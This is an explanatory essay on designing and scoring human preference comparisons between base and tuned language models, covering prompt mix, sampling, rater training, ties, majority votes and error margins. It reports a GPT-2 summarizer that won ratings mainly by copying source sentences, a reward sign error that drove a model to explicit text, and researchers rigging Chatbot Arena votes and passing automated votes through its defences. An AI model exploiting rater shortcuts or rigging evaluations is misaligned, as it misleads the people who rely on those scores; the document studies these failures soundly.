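Many recent papers use "base model" for whatever model they started from, even if it has already been through instruction tuning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people preferred its model's stories to those of "the base model" 70.5% of the time. Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs, in random order. The comparison model was Qwen3-4B, and the paper later notes that "all baseline models come instruction-tuned".

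The 70.5% therefore measures what one more round of training added to a model that could already follow instructions. That round used no human votes, because the starting model itself compared pairs of stories against a growing list of criteria. The figure nearly matches InstructGPT's 71% against prompted GPT-3, but it comes from a different kind of comparison and covers only creative writing.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly compares a model trained with reinforcement learning to "the base policy", "policy" being the usual word for the model under training. By majority vote, human raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the base policy in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The test was small and used non-expert raters, and the researchers treat it as a diagnostic check. Here too, "base" means the model at the start of the experiment,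 and a reader has to find out what training it had already received.

Bai and colleagues compared most of their models with a 52-billion-parameter model trained to respond as if every prompt began with example conversations. They report that it performs much like a plain language model with those conversations in its prompt. Preference rates against it are therefore more comparable to InstructGPT's 71% against GPT-3 prompted with examples than to its 85% against GPT-3 without them.

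Newer base models may differ from those of 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent ones such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively "clean". A base model trained on many assistant-style answers should produce them more readily, which would lower the rate at which people prefer the tuned model. A fall in that rate over the years could therefore come from changes in the base models, even if tuning is as effective as before.

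### Instructions, continuations and the mix of tasks

Tuned models have an advantage on prompts that give instructions. Their lead should be smaller on prompts that ask the model to continue a text, although InstructGPT's lead barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3.

The overall preference rate is an average across kinds of request, so it depends on how many of each kind the test includes. Suppose raters prefer a tuned model in 90% of comparisons on instructions and 60% on continuations. The overall rate would be 84% in a test with 80% instructions and 66% in a test with 20% instructions, even with the same models and raters. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting a separate rate for each kind of request, as long as each group is large enough.

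Harmful requests can greatly widen the gap between base and tuned models. They made up a fifth of the set from which Lin and colleagues drew their human test. OpenAI's models graded the responses, giving raw Llama-2-70b 3.70 for helpfulness on the ordinary requests and its RLHF-tuned version 4.50. On the harmful requests, the safety scores were 1.50 and 5.00. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, like the one about the murder mystery, can put a cautious tuned model at a disadvantage.

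Longer conversations also favour tuned models, judging by Zhao and colleagues' second-turn scores. A test of single questions would miss most of that difference. Very easy requests tend to hide any difference, because both models' answers will be good enough.

The source of the prompts also matters. In the comparison with human writers, the order of Anthropic's two models did not fit the paper's other rankings. Bai and colleagues presume this happened because the prompts differed from what crowd workers usually ask. For *LIMA*, one group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had been in close contact and shared some assumptions, which may have given their model a small advantage.

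Dubois and colleagues checked whether their prompts resembled real use. They combined requests from five public test sets, guided by the requests people had typed into a public demo. They then had automatic judges compare 11 models with Davinci003, both on the combined set and on 200 requests from the demo. The two sets of preference rates matched closely, with an R² of 0.97. Other testers could copy this check, but it only supports conclusions about similar users. The demo requests were also fairly simple and single-turn.

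### Sampling settings and cut-off answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the tester has to decide how to pick one. The main control is temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so lower temperatures favour likely tokens more. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p, such as 0.9. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

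Base models are more sensitive to these settings, because one odd word can send the rest of the text off course. If a base model has a 1% chance per token of picking such a word, it will get through a 200-token answer without one only 13% of the time. Lowering the chance to 0.1% raises that figure to 82%.

When Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature and top-p for Mistral-7B-v0.2, the tuned version did about equally well at every setting, while the base model's performance depended heavily on the settings, above all on temperature. At temperature zero, with a repetition penalty, the base model scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench without any examples in the prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Some of the base model's apparent inability to follow instructions may therefore come from sampling at too high a temperature.

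Giving both models the same sampling settings is not always fair. Bai and colleagues stopped using top-p because raters liked their RLHF-tuned models better without it, and they applied the change to the comparison model too. This suited the tuned models and may have hurt the comparison model. Lin and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero but added a repetition penalty only for the base models, to stop them from degenerating. A better approach is to find good settings for each model on prompts that aren't in the test, and fix them before the test.

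The tester also has to decide where a base model's answer ends. Tuned models learn where to stop during training. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, ended every turn in their training examples with a special marker. A base model may give a good answer and then carry on with a new question or unrelated text until it reaches the length limit. If raters see all of it, they will probably rate the answer lower. If the tester cuts the text where the new question starts, the same answer may win. Lin and colleagues used a template with markers around each answer, which makes this easier.

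A low token limit can also cut off a good answer, which hurts whichever model writes more. Dubois and colleagues allowed most of their models 300 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues allowed 2,048.

Asking for shorter answers can matter just as much. To keep lengths comparable, Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. Human raters preferred its answers to Davinci003's 52.9% of the time, less often than they preferred those of the tuned LLaMA 7B. With the same limit, the automatic judges preferred ChatGPT 61.4% of the time. In a related test with no limit and a slightly different automatic judge, the rate was 89%.

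## Choosing raters and telling them what to judge

In an early test of RLHF at OpenAI, raters preferred the tuned model's summaries to the base model's in 96% of comparisons. But the researchers later doubted that the raters had been judging the summaries' quality.

### A summarizer that learned to copy

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned GPT-2, a base model with 774 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The posts came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a dataset of posts that include their writers' own short summaries, and the articles came from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Workers from Scale AI repeatedly picked the best of four summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices, then used it to tune GPT-2 with reinforcement learning, without an SFT step.

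For the final test, the researchers took 1,024 texts from each collection. Three workers from the same company judged the summaries of each text under the same instructions as in training, and the majority decided the winner.

| Tuned GPT-2 compared with | Preference rate, Reddit posts | Preference rate, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after SFT on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
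| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The tuned model easily beat human writers but lost to a method that copied the first three sentences. It also mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. It varied what it copied, and its summaries opened with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi".

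An advantage of copying is that a sentence taken whole from the source is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the tuned model's were accurate, compared with 8 of the SFT model's and 6 of the base model's. The SFT model used its own words but often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. The researchers had told raters to mark down information that wasn't in the post and had said nothing against copying, so raters who chose the copied text were following the instructions.

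Accuracy is a less convincing explanation for the 96% rate against human writers. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that raters worked quickly by mainly checking whether a summary copied the source, which is easy to see. Collecting votes continuously while the model trained made quality control harder, and the researchers did not detect this habit but inferred it from the results. They do not report how many of the human summaries were accurate, which would help test their explanation.

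The agreement rates fit this explanation. When two raters each picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. The raters may have shared a standard that the researchers did not hold. But the evidence is weak because the 38% has a margin of five points and the pattern did not appear in a second task, which was to choose the happiest continuation of a story.

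Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to test a model with the same people whose judgments trained it, because their votes may not capture what the researchers care about. A very high preference rate doesn't rule out this problem, since raters who share a shortcut can push the rate towards 100%, whereas random voting would pull it towards 50%. New raters, like those OpenAI later used to check InstructGPT, protect against the habits of one team, but they may take the same shortcut if the task makes it easy.

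### Training and supervising raters

OpenAI's next study of summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), used larger models and changed how the raters worked. The researchers defined a good summary as one they would judge to be good themselves, and tried to hire and train raters who would judge the same way. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few raters before writing instructions for a larger group.

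New raters went through a paid training round. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They collected votes in large batches, which left time to check the work between rounds of training.

Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they understood each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss, and probably made it harder to judge a summary just by looking for copied sentences. The researchers paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison, so raters had less reason to rush. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed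 the raters who performed worst.

On pairs of summaries from a 1.3B SFT model, raters agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement on pairs, so these rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for picking one summary out of four. Across all the training comparisons, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on average, from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

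Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or led them to adopt the same view. Taking the majority choice of three raters also raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

These raters preferred a 1.3B RLHF model to the human-written Reddit summaries 61% of the time, compared with 96% in the earlier study. They also rated summaries poorly when they just copied part of a Reddit post. Better supervision probably explains some of this change, but the human summaries were also better. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered the collection for quality and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and their reward model gave lower scores to the ones they discarded.

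Even the trained raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers checked this result by hand and generally agreed with the raters. A preference for copied text can therefore be sound, but a tester has to read some of the answers to know.

Raters' standards can also drift during a long project. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between the SFT model's summaries and human summaries in most batches and tracked the preference rate, which stayed roughly constant. This check takes little extra work, and any test that runs for weeks could use it.

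When raters agree more with researchers, their votes reflect the researchers' standard more faithfully. Stiennon and colleagues consider it reasonable to use that standard for summaries, but probably inappropriate where people disagree about how a model should behave. In those cases, they recommend hiring raters from the groups the model affects.

### What the instructions decide

The two summary studies gave raters different priorities. For Reddit posts, the only fault listed in the 2019 instructions was including information from outside the post. The 2020 instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and matching its style. A summary that accurately copies a sentence from the post but misses the point does well under the 2019 instructions and badly under the 2020 ones.

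For a general assistant, the order in which raters prioritize helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can decide which answer they prefer. On the request for help with stealing from a grocery store, a rater who puts helpfulness first, as in InstructGPT's training, should choose InstructGPT's usable advice over GPT-3's useless list of questions. Under the rules of the final test, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the same rater should probably choose GPT-3's answer, which would change the preference rate even though the answers were the same.

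Instructions also have to define each term. Ouyang and colleagues counted it as helpful to write clearly and to ask for clarification when the task was too confusing, and as unhelpful to ramble. If two answers were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if the task did not make clear which one that was. The team revised its instructions during the project, so the published excerpt may not match the rules used for every training judgment.

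A programming error in the 2019 study showed how strongly one instruction can affect a model. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters never to choose sexually explicit story continuations. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what raters liked least. It also reversed the drift penalty, and this second reversal kept the text fluent. The model soon wrote only explicit text, however innocent the opening.

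Letting raters skip prompts changes which requests the preference rate covers. If raters skip many ambiguous requests, as InstructGPT's raters were free to do, the rate applies mainly to clear ones, although real users send both kinds. Raters who must judge every prompt will sometimes have to guess what the user meant. A tester can allow skipping and report how often raters skipped and which kinds of requests they skipped.

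What raters are asked also matters. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and then compare them on five questions. People declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities, or that the models are similarly safe. Either way, a person may choose an overall winner without having found any difference in how trustworthy the models are.

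The rankings also depended on what raters were asked to judge. xAI's Grok 3 came second of 28 models for task performance and reasoning, but eighth for communication style. Raters who are asked only which answer is "better" must each decide how much these qualities count.

Some researchers leave that decision to the raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and gave them no definition of a good answer. Participants wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. This approach suits a study of what different people want, but it makes the scores harder to explain, because one person may have rewarded accuracy and another warmth.

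### Whether votes reflect stable preferences

Every method so far assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should test this assumption before they combine votes or train on them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. For example, adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically shift the distribution of answers.

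The researchers divide responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM participants who rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
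| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, which depends on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a faulty task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, sometimes not yet settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

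These counts don't show how common each type is among all votes, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends partly on the content being rated. A changing score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. PRISM participants also saw several answers side by side, so an identical greeting may have looked better or worse depending on the answers shown with it.

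Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- whether a person gives the same answer to the same question at a later time
- whether the answer survives a change of wording that keeps the meaning
- whether it survives a change in the order of the options
- whether the person takes a similar position on different questions about the same value

A rater can pass all four checks and still judge something other than what the study intended. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both are consistent, but they are judging different qualities. Researchers would need to interview raters or compare response patterns across groups to find the difference.

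The researchers ran the wording test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language.

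Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which suggests that inconsistency does not simply average out across raters. The scale itself could explain part of this difference, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters also leaves fewer votes per prompt, which alone can reverse a close majority.

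The researchers found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted how consistent raters were, so they offer little help in selecting raters for consistency. The researchers also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tried something similar, leaving out raters who agreed less often with the others, and found that it did not help their reward model.

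Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many votes reflect real preferences, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They expect votes to be reliable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, already hold stable views, and are given a task that captures those views without distorting them. They also note that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question.

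Many comparisons between raw base models and tuned models meet these conditions. For example, a person who asked for a story about a frog has a good reason to prefer a story to three more writing assignments. The objection is stronger when both answers are competent and differ mainly in tone, caution or political balance, as they may in a comparison of an RLHF model with its SFT version. The evidence for the objection also comes from scores on a scale rather than pairwise votes, and a person whose scores vary by 20 points may still choose the same answer each time.

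### What people say they value and what they reward

A tester might ask raters what they value to learn why they voted as they did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how well this works. Before their conversations, PRISM participants had rated the importance of seven qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual and informative answers 89, and agreement with the person's own values only 54. The researchers compared these ratings with the scores that 1,396 participants later gave to 29,347 answers.

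They first estimated which features went with higher scores among answers to the same prompt, holding constant the other features, the model and the position on the screen. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusal and disclaimer language subtracted 2.1. The importance survey had not covered any of these features.

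The researchers then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They measured each quality in the text, using, for example, the density of numbers and capitalized words for factual and informative answers. On average, people who prioritized a quality more gave only 0.09 extra points for its text measure, which is indistinguishable from zero.

People may still have reported their values accurately, because most of the text measures barely matched what participants perceived. Counting numbers and capital letters, for example, cannot show whether an answer is true. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, stated priorities predicted scores. People who cared more about a quality gave relatively higher scores to models that others saw as strong on it, by an average of 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers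 paired each priority with impressions of a different quality.

People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favored long answers less in later ones. Their general priorities did not predict how much they favored long answers. A tester who wants to know whether raters like long answers should therefore ask about length directly.

People's stated reasons for a choice matched their impressions of the answer more closely than its measurable features. Longer answers also tended to seem more factual and informative. So a rater may sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative, even if its length helped make it seem so. Chen and colleagues cannot show that length caused this impression, and their data cover only models from 2023 that were told to stay within about 50 words.

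### Crowd workers and experts

Experts can notice faults that crowd workers miss, but how much the two groups differ depends on the task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares their ratings on 21 components of empathy. The median agreement between crowd workers and experts was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the components.

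Generous scoring does little harm in a pairwise test if it raises both answers equally. It matters more if raters find nearly everything excellent and stop noticing differences in quality. They may then choose for another reason, such as which answer is easier to read.

Averaging ratings can make up for part of the gap. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports ratings of how much answers soothe, reframe or endorse when people seek emotional support. The figures below use the same kind of scale, but the one for agreement between lay raters is a slightly different statistic.

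| Agreement between | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| The lay average and the expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Individual lay raters agreed little with one another, but their average ratings matched the experts' moderately well. Even the experts often disagreed about endorsement, so a study that hires specialists still needs several raters.

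Averaging cannot correct an error that most raters share. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd workers' median score for the consistency of summaries had an agreement of −0.35 with experts, which is worse than chance. Gemma 3, a Google language model used as a judge, reached 0.65. The crowd workers also failed to distinguish consistency from coherence, relevance and fluency, so a tester would have learned little more by asking about all four than by asking about one.

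Experts are more reliable judges of factual or professional correctness, because a fluent mistake can mislead people who lack the knowledge to catch it. For comfort or enjoyment, the best judge is the person who asked. A therapist, for example, can assess whether a reply follows good practice but can't know as well as the recipient whether it was comforting.

### Users and demographic groups

People who judge answers to their own requests know what they meant. They also choose the topics, so changing the raters usually changes the prompts. In PRISM, the open model Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could choose any subject, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

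Kirk and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and Zephyr-7B did significantly better. PRISM's participants were steered towards values and controversy, while arena users more often brought coding and other practical tasks. The researchers suggest that this difference in topics, the greater diversity of PRISM's participants or their incentives may explain the results, but the data are not enough to separate these causes.

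Rankings within PRISM also changed with location. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because drawing random samples of 100 participants also reshuffled the top models. No model satisfied everyone. American participants chose the most popular model about 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others, compared with 25% for a random pick.

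Model rankings varied most by age in the study by Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it came second and tenth.

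Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in votes could move one several places. But majorities in different groups can also disagree about which of two models is better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences of this kind in votes from LMArena.

The mix of raters can then decide the result. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A to model B, but 45% of older people do. If three quarters of the raters are under 35, as in the survey of InstructGPT's raters, model A wins 56% of the votes. In a population where 30% are under 35, it would lose with 49.5%. Petrova and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting their results to match census figures for age, ethnicity and politics. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how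 often a person uses AI.

These studies mostly compare models that already answer requests competently, so they don't show that any group prefers raw base models. Groups would have to disagree more to reverse a preference rate as high as InstructGPT's 85% than to reverse a lead of a few points.

People's preferences also overlap enough for training on pooled ratings to help. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was a shared model trained on everyone's pooled earlier ratings, and another had also learned each participant's individual preferences. People preferred both to the instruction-tuned Llama that training had started from, but the personalized model did only marginally better than the shared one.

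This may reflect the amount of data as much as how similar people are. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much PRISM participants rewarded length and some other features, but also found that about six conversations per person were too few to estimate those differences well.

*PRISM-X* also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each of the 530 participants, based on their profiles. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than is possible given how consistent people are in their own judgments. They also talked about different topics and were more strongly influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen.

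## Turning votes into a rate

After raters judge the answers, the tester combines their judgments into a percentage. The counting method can change that percentage by ten points or more, even with the same models, prompts and raters.

### Choices, rankings and scores

Raters can choose between two answers, rank several, or score each one on a scale. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but these are not separate judgments, because a rater who misreads one answer affects eight of them. Scores can show how far apart two answers are, but two answers with the same score count as a tie even if the rater would prefer one of them.

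Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both pairwise choices and scores from 1 to 7 for the same 500 pairs of answers. They treated the answer with the higher score as the winner, and found that the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and in 14% the two formats produced opposite winners. Raters also disagreed with each other when using the same format. A fourth rater's pairwise choices matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

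The format also changed how much a model seemed to improve. The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, which they call the base model although it had already been through SFT. They trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its pairwise choices. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each request, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human raters compared the answers to 553 requests with Davinci003's. When raters chose between the two answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, and the answers picked by the two reward models won 39.2% and 45.1%. The table shows the gains over the ordinary answers in each format.

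| Reward model learned from | Gain when raters chose between answers | Gain when raters scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Pairwise choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Answers picked by the second reward model, which was trained on pairwise choices, gained 11.2 points in pairwise testing and 4.3 in scoring. That model looked much better than the first in pairwise testing, but scoring showed no meaningful difference between them. Each reward model did best when tested in the format it was trained on, and the pattern was similar when GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced the human raters. A team that both trains and tests with pairwise choices may therefore measure a larger gain than it would with scores.

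*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a closer match between the formats, with a correlation of 0.90 between raters' preferences and the difference in helpfulness scores. Even so, a scale with few points turns many preferences into ties. When two answers had the same score on the five-point scale, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging scores can even reverse a preference. Suppose a rater judges value on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but must give whole-number scores and always rounds up. Model A's answers are all worth 2.9, so they all score 3. Half of model B's answers are worth 3.1 and score 4, and the other half are worth 2.1 and score 3. Model A is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but model B has the higher average score, by 3.5 to 3. Rounding adds less than a point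 to any answer, so this reversal can happen only when the models' average values are less than a point apart. Gaps this small are common because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones.

Raters also use scales differently. If one rater gives scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100, their average mixes differences in how they use the scale with differences in their opinions. And if one rater spreads scores over the whole scale while others stay near the middle, that rater has more influence on the average.

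Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the usual method, averaging scores on a five-point scale, on stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five results, mainly that raters would prefer each model to the next smaller one. Average scores produced only two. All five appeared when the researchers instead showed raters stories from two systems and asked how likely they were to prefer one system to the other. The researchers based their expectations on model size and earlier research, so they assumed that larger models write better stories.

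### Answer order

Some raters may favour whichever answer they see first or second. Suppose raters would prefer the tuned model 85% of the time if order had no effect, but in 10% of comparisons they pick the second answer regardless of its content. If the tuned model's answer always comes second, its preference rate is 0.9 × 85% + 10% = 86.5%. If it always comes first, the rate is 76.5%.

When the responses are shown in random order, the rate is 81.5%. Random order keeps position from favoring either model, but votes that depend only on position still pull the rate towards 50%.

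The raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* tended to prefer the second answer. The researchers suggest that the second answer may have made a stronger impression because it came later, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomizing the order of the answers would have made the explanation about stronger models unlikely.

A tester can also measure the effect of order. In an experiment in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), raters saw 15 pairs of answers and then the same pairs with the order reversed. The researchers counted how often order seemed to determine the choice. Careless raters will also change their choices, so it helps to check whether the changes favour one position, since random changes should favour both about equally.

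### Ties

Testers treat ties in several ways, and the differences can be large. The results of the small human test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* (50.7% wins, 8.7% losses and 40.6% ties for the trained model) support four different percentages:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only wins | 50.7 | 50.7% |
| Give each model half a win | 50.7 + 20.3 | 71.0% |
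| Leave ties out | 50.7 / (50.7 + 8.7) | 85.4% |
| Count ties as successes ("equal or better") | 50.7 + 40.6 | 91.3% |

Leaving ties out shows which model wins when raters see a difference, while counting a tie as half a win for each model shows how the models compare over all the prompts. Either can be useful, but a reader needs the shares of wins, losses and ties to compare studies.

Chatbot Arena has used a slightly different form of the half-win method. The site counts each win or loss twice, and each tie as one win and one loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A tie therefore pulls the two models' scores together.

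*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions whether ties show that two models are equally good. In three sets of arena votes, 30–40% were ties. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where two competent models tend to give the same answer. Ties were about as common between models with quite different ratings as between closely rated ones, though slightly rarer when the gap was very large.

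Tang and colleagues also predicted each vote in order, using the ratings from earlier votes. Their predictions improved by about 1–3% when they left the ratings unchanged after a tie, even though ties were still among the results to predict. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a tie is often better evidence about the prompt than about the models.

That is a reason to avoid filling a test with easy prompts, but it doesn't always justify leaving ties out. If most of a product's users ask easy questions that both models answer well, the ties correctly show that those users would gain little from switching.

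### Majority votes

Some studies have three raters judge each pair and count only the majority's choice. If each rater independently prefers the tuned model's answer with a probability of 70%, the probability that at least two of the three prefer it is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three raters each independently prefer the tuned model 70% of the time, counting only their majority vote raises the preference rate from 70% to 78%, although no rater has changed their mind. With five raters it would be 84%. A rate based on majority votes therefore can't be compared directly with one based on single votes, as most of InstructGPT's rates are.

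Ziegler and colleagues' 96% rate for GPT-2's Reddit summaries came from majority votes among three raters. Under the same assumptions, each rater would have preferred the tuned model's summary about 88% of the time.

The size of the increase depends on how disagreement is spread across prompts. Suppose the tuned model has a 90% chance of winning each vote on half the prompts and a 50% chance on the other half. The average is still 70%, but the majority rate is only 74%. If raters always agree and the tuned model wins on 70% of prompts, the majority rate is also 70%. Converting exactly between the two kinds of rate requires the individual votes.

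When raters can call a tie, three raters may give three different verdicts. In that case, Bansal and colleagues picked one of the verdicts at random. They counted two votes for a tie and one for an answer as a tie. Other rules would give different rates from the same votes.

### Random votes

A rater who clicks without reading gives each model half of those votes, on average. If the true preference rate is p and a share r of all votes is random, the measured rate is

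(1 − r) × p + r/2

If 20% of votes are random and split evenly between the two models, a true preference rate of 85% appears as 0.8 × 85% + 10% = 78%, and a true rate of 60% appears as 58%. Random votes therefore shrink large leads most, and even a model that was always truly preferred would get only 90% of the votes. Random votes don't change which model is ahead, except by chance.

Random votes matter more in a ranking of many closely matched models. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. The 10% is an assumption, because the researchers could not estimate how many of the site's voters are careless.

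Votes cast to promote a particular model distort a ranking more than random votes do. When Zhao, Rush and Goyal changed 10% of the votes to favour the model they wanted to promote, Llama-2-7b-chat rose to 17th and Mistral-7b-instruct to 29th. Their program could identify each model's answers at least about 90% of the time, so hiding the models' names would not prevent this kind of voting. They also got 100 automated queries and votes past the live site's defences, voting only for ties to avoid distorting the results.

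Removing raters who often disagree with others is risky because careful raters disagree too. The same researchers had four computer science students grade answers to open questions, such as how to improve education. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, yet agreed very little. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since careful raters tend to agree more about models than about individual answers.

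### Margins of error

Even with perfect raters, a test uses only some of the prompts that people might send. If a test has n independent comparisons and the preference rate is p, the standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary if the tester repeated the test, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors. For InstructGPT's 85 ± 3%, the number of independent comparisons must therefore be about

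n = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 540

Ouyang and colleagues rounded the margin of error to a whole number, so any test of about 400 to 780 comparisons would fit. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many comparisons.

This formula treats every vote as independent. But if a rater dislikes long answers, that dislike affects all of that rater's votes. Similarly, when several raters judge the same prompt, an unusually good or bad answer affects all of their votes on it.

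Statisticians account for raters who vote more than once by multiplying the square of the standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per rater and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater. Suppose 18 raters each make 30 of the 540 comparisons, and ρ is only 0.05. The multiplier is then 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 540 votes contain about as much information as 220 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to 4.7.

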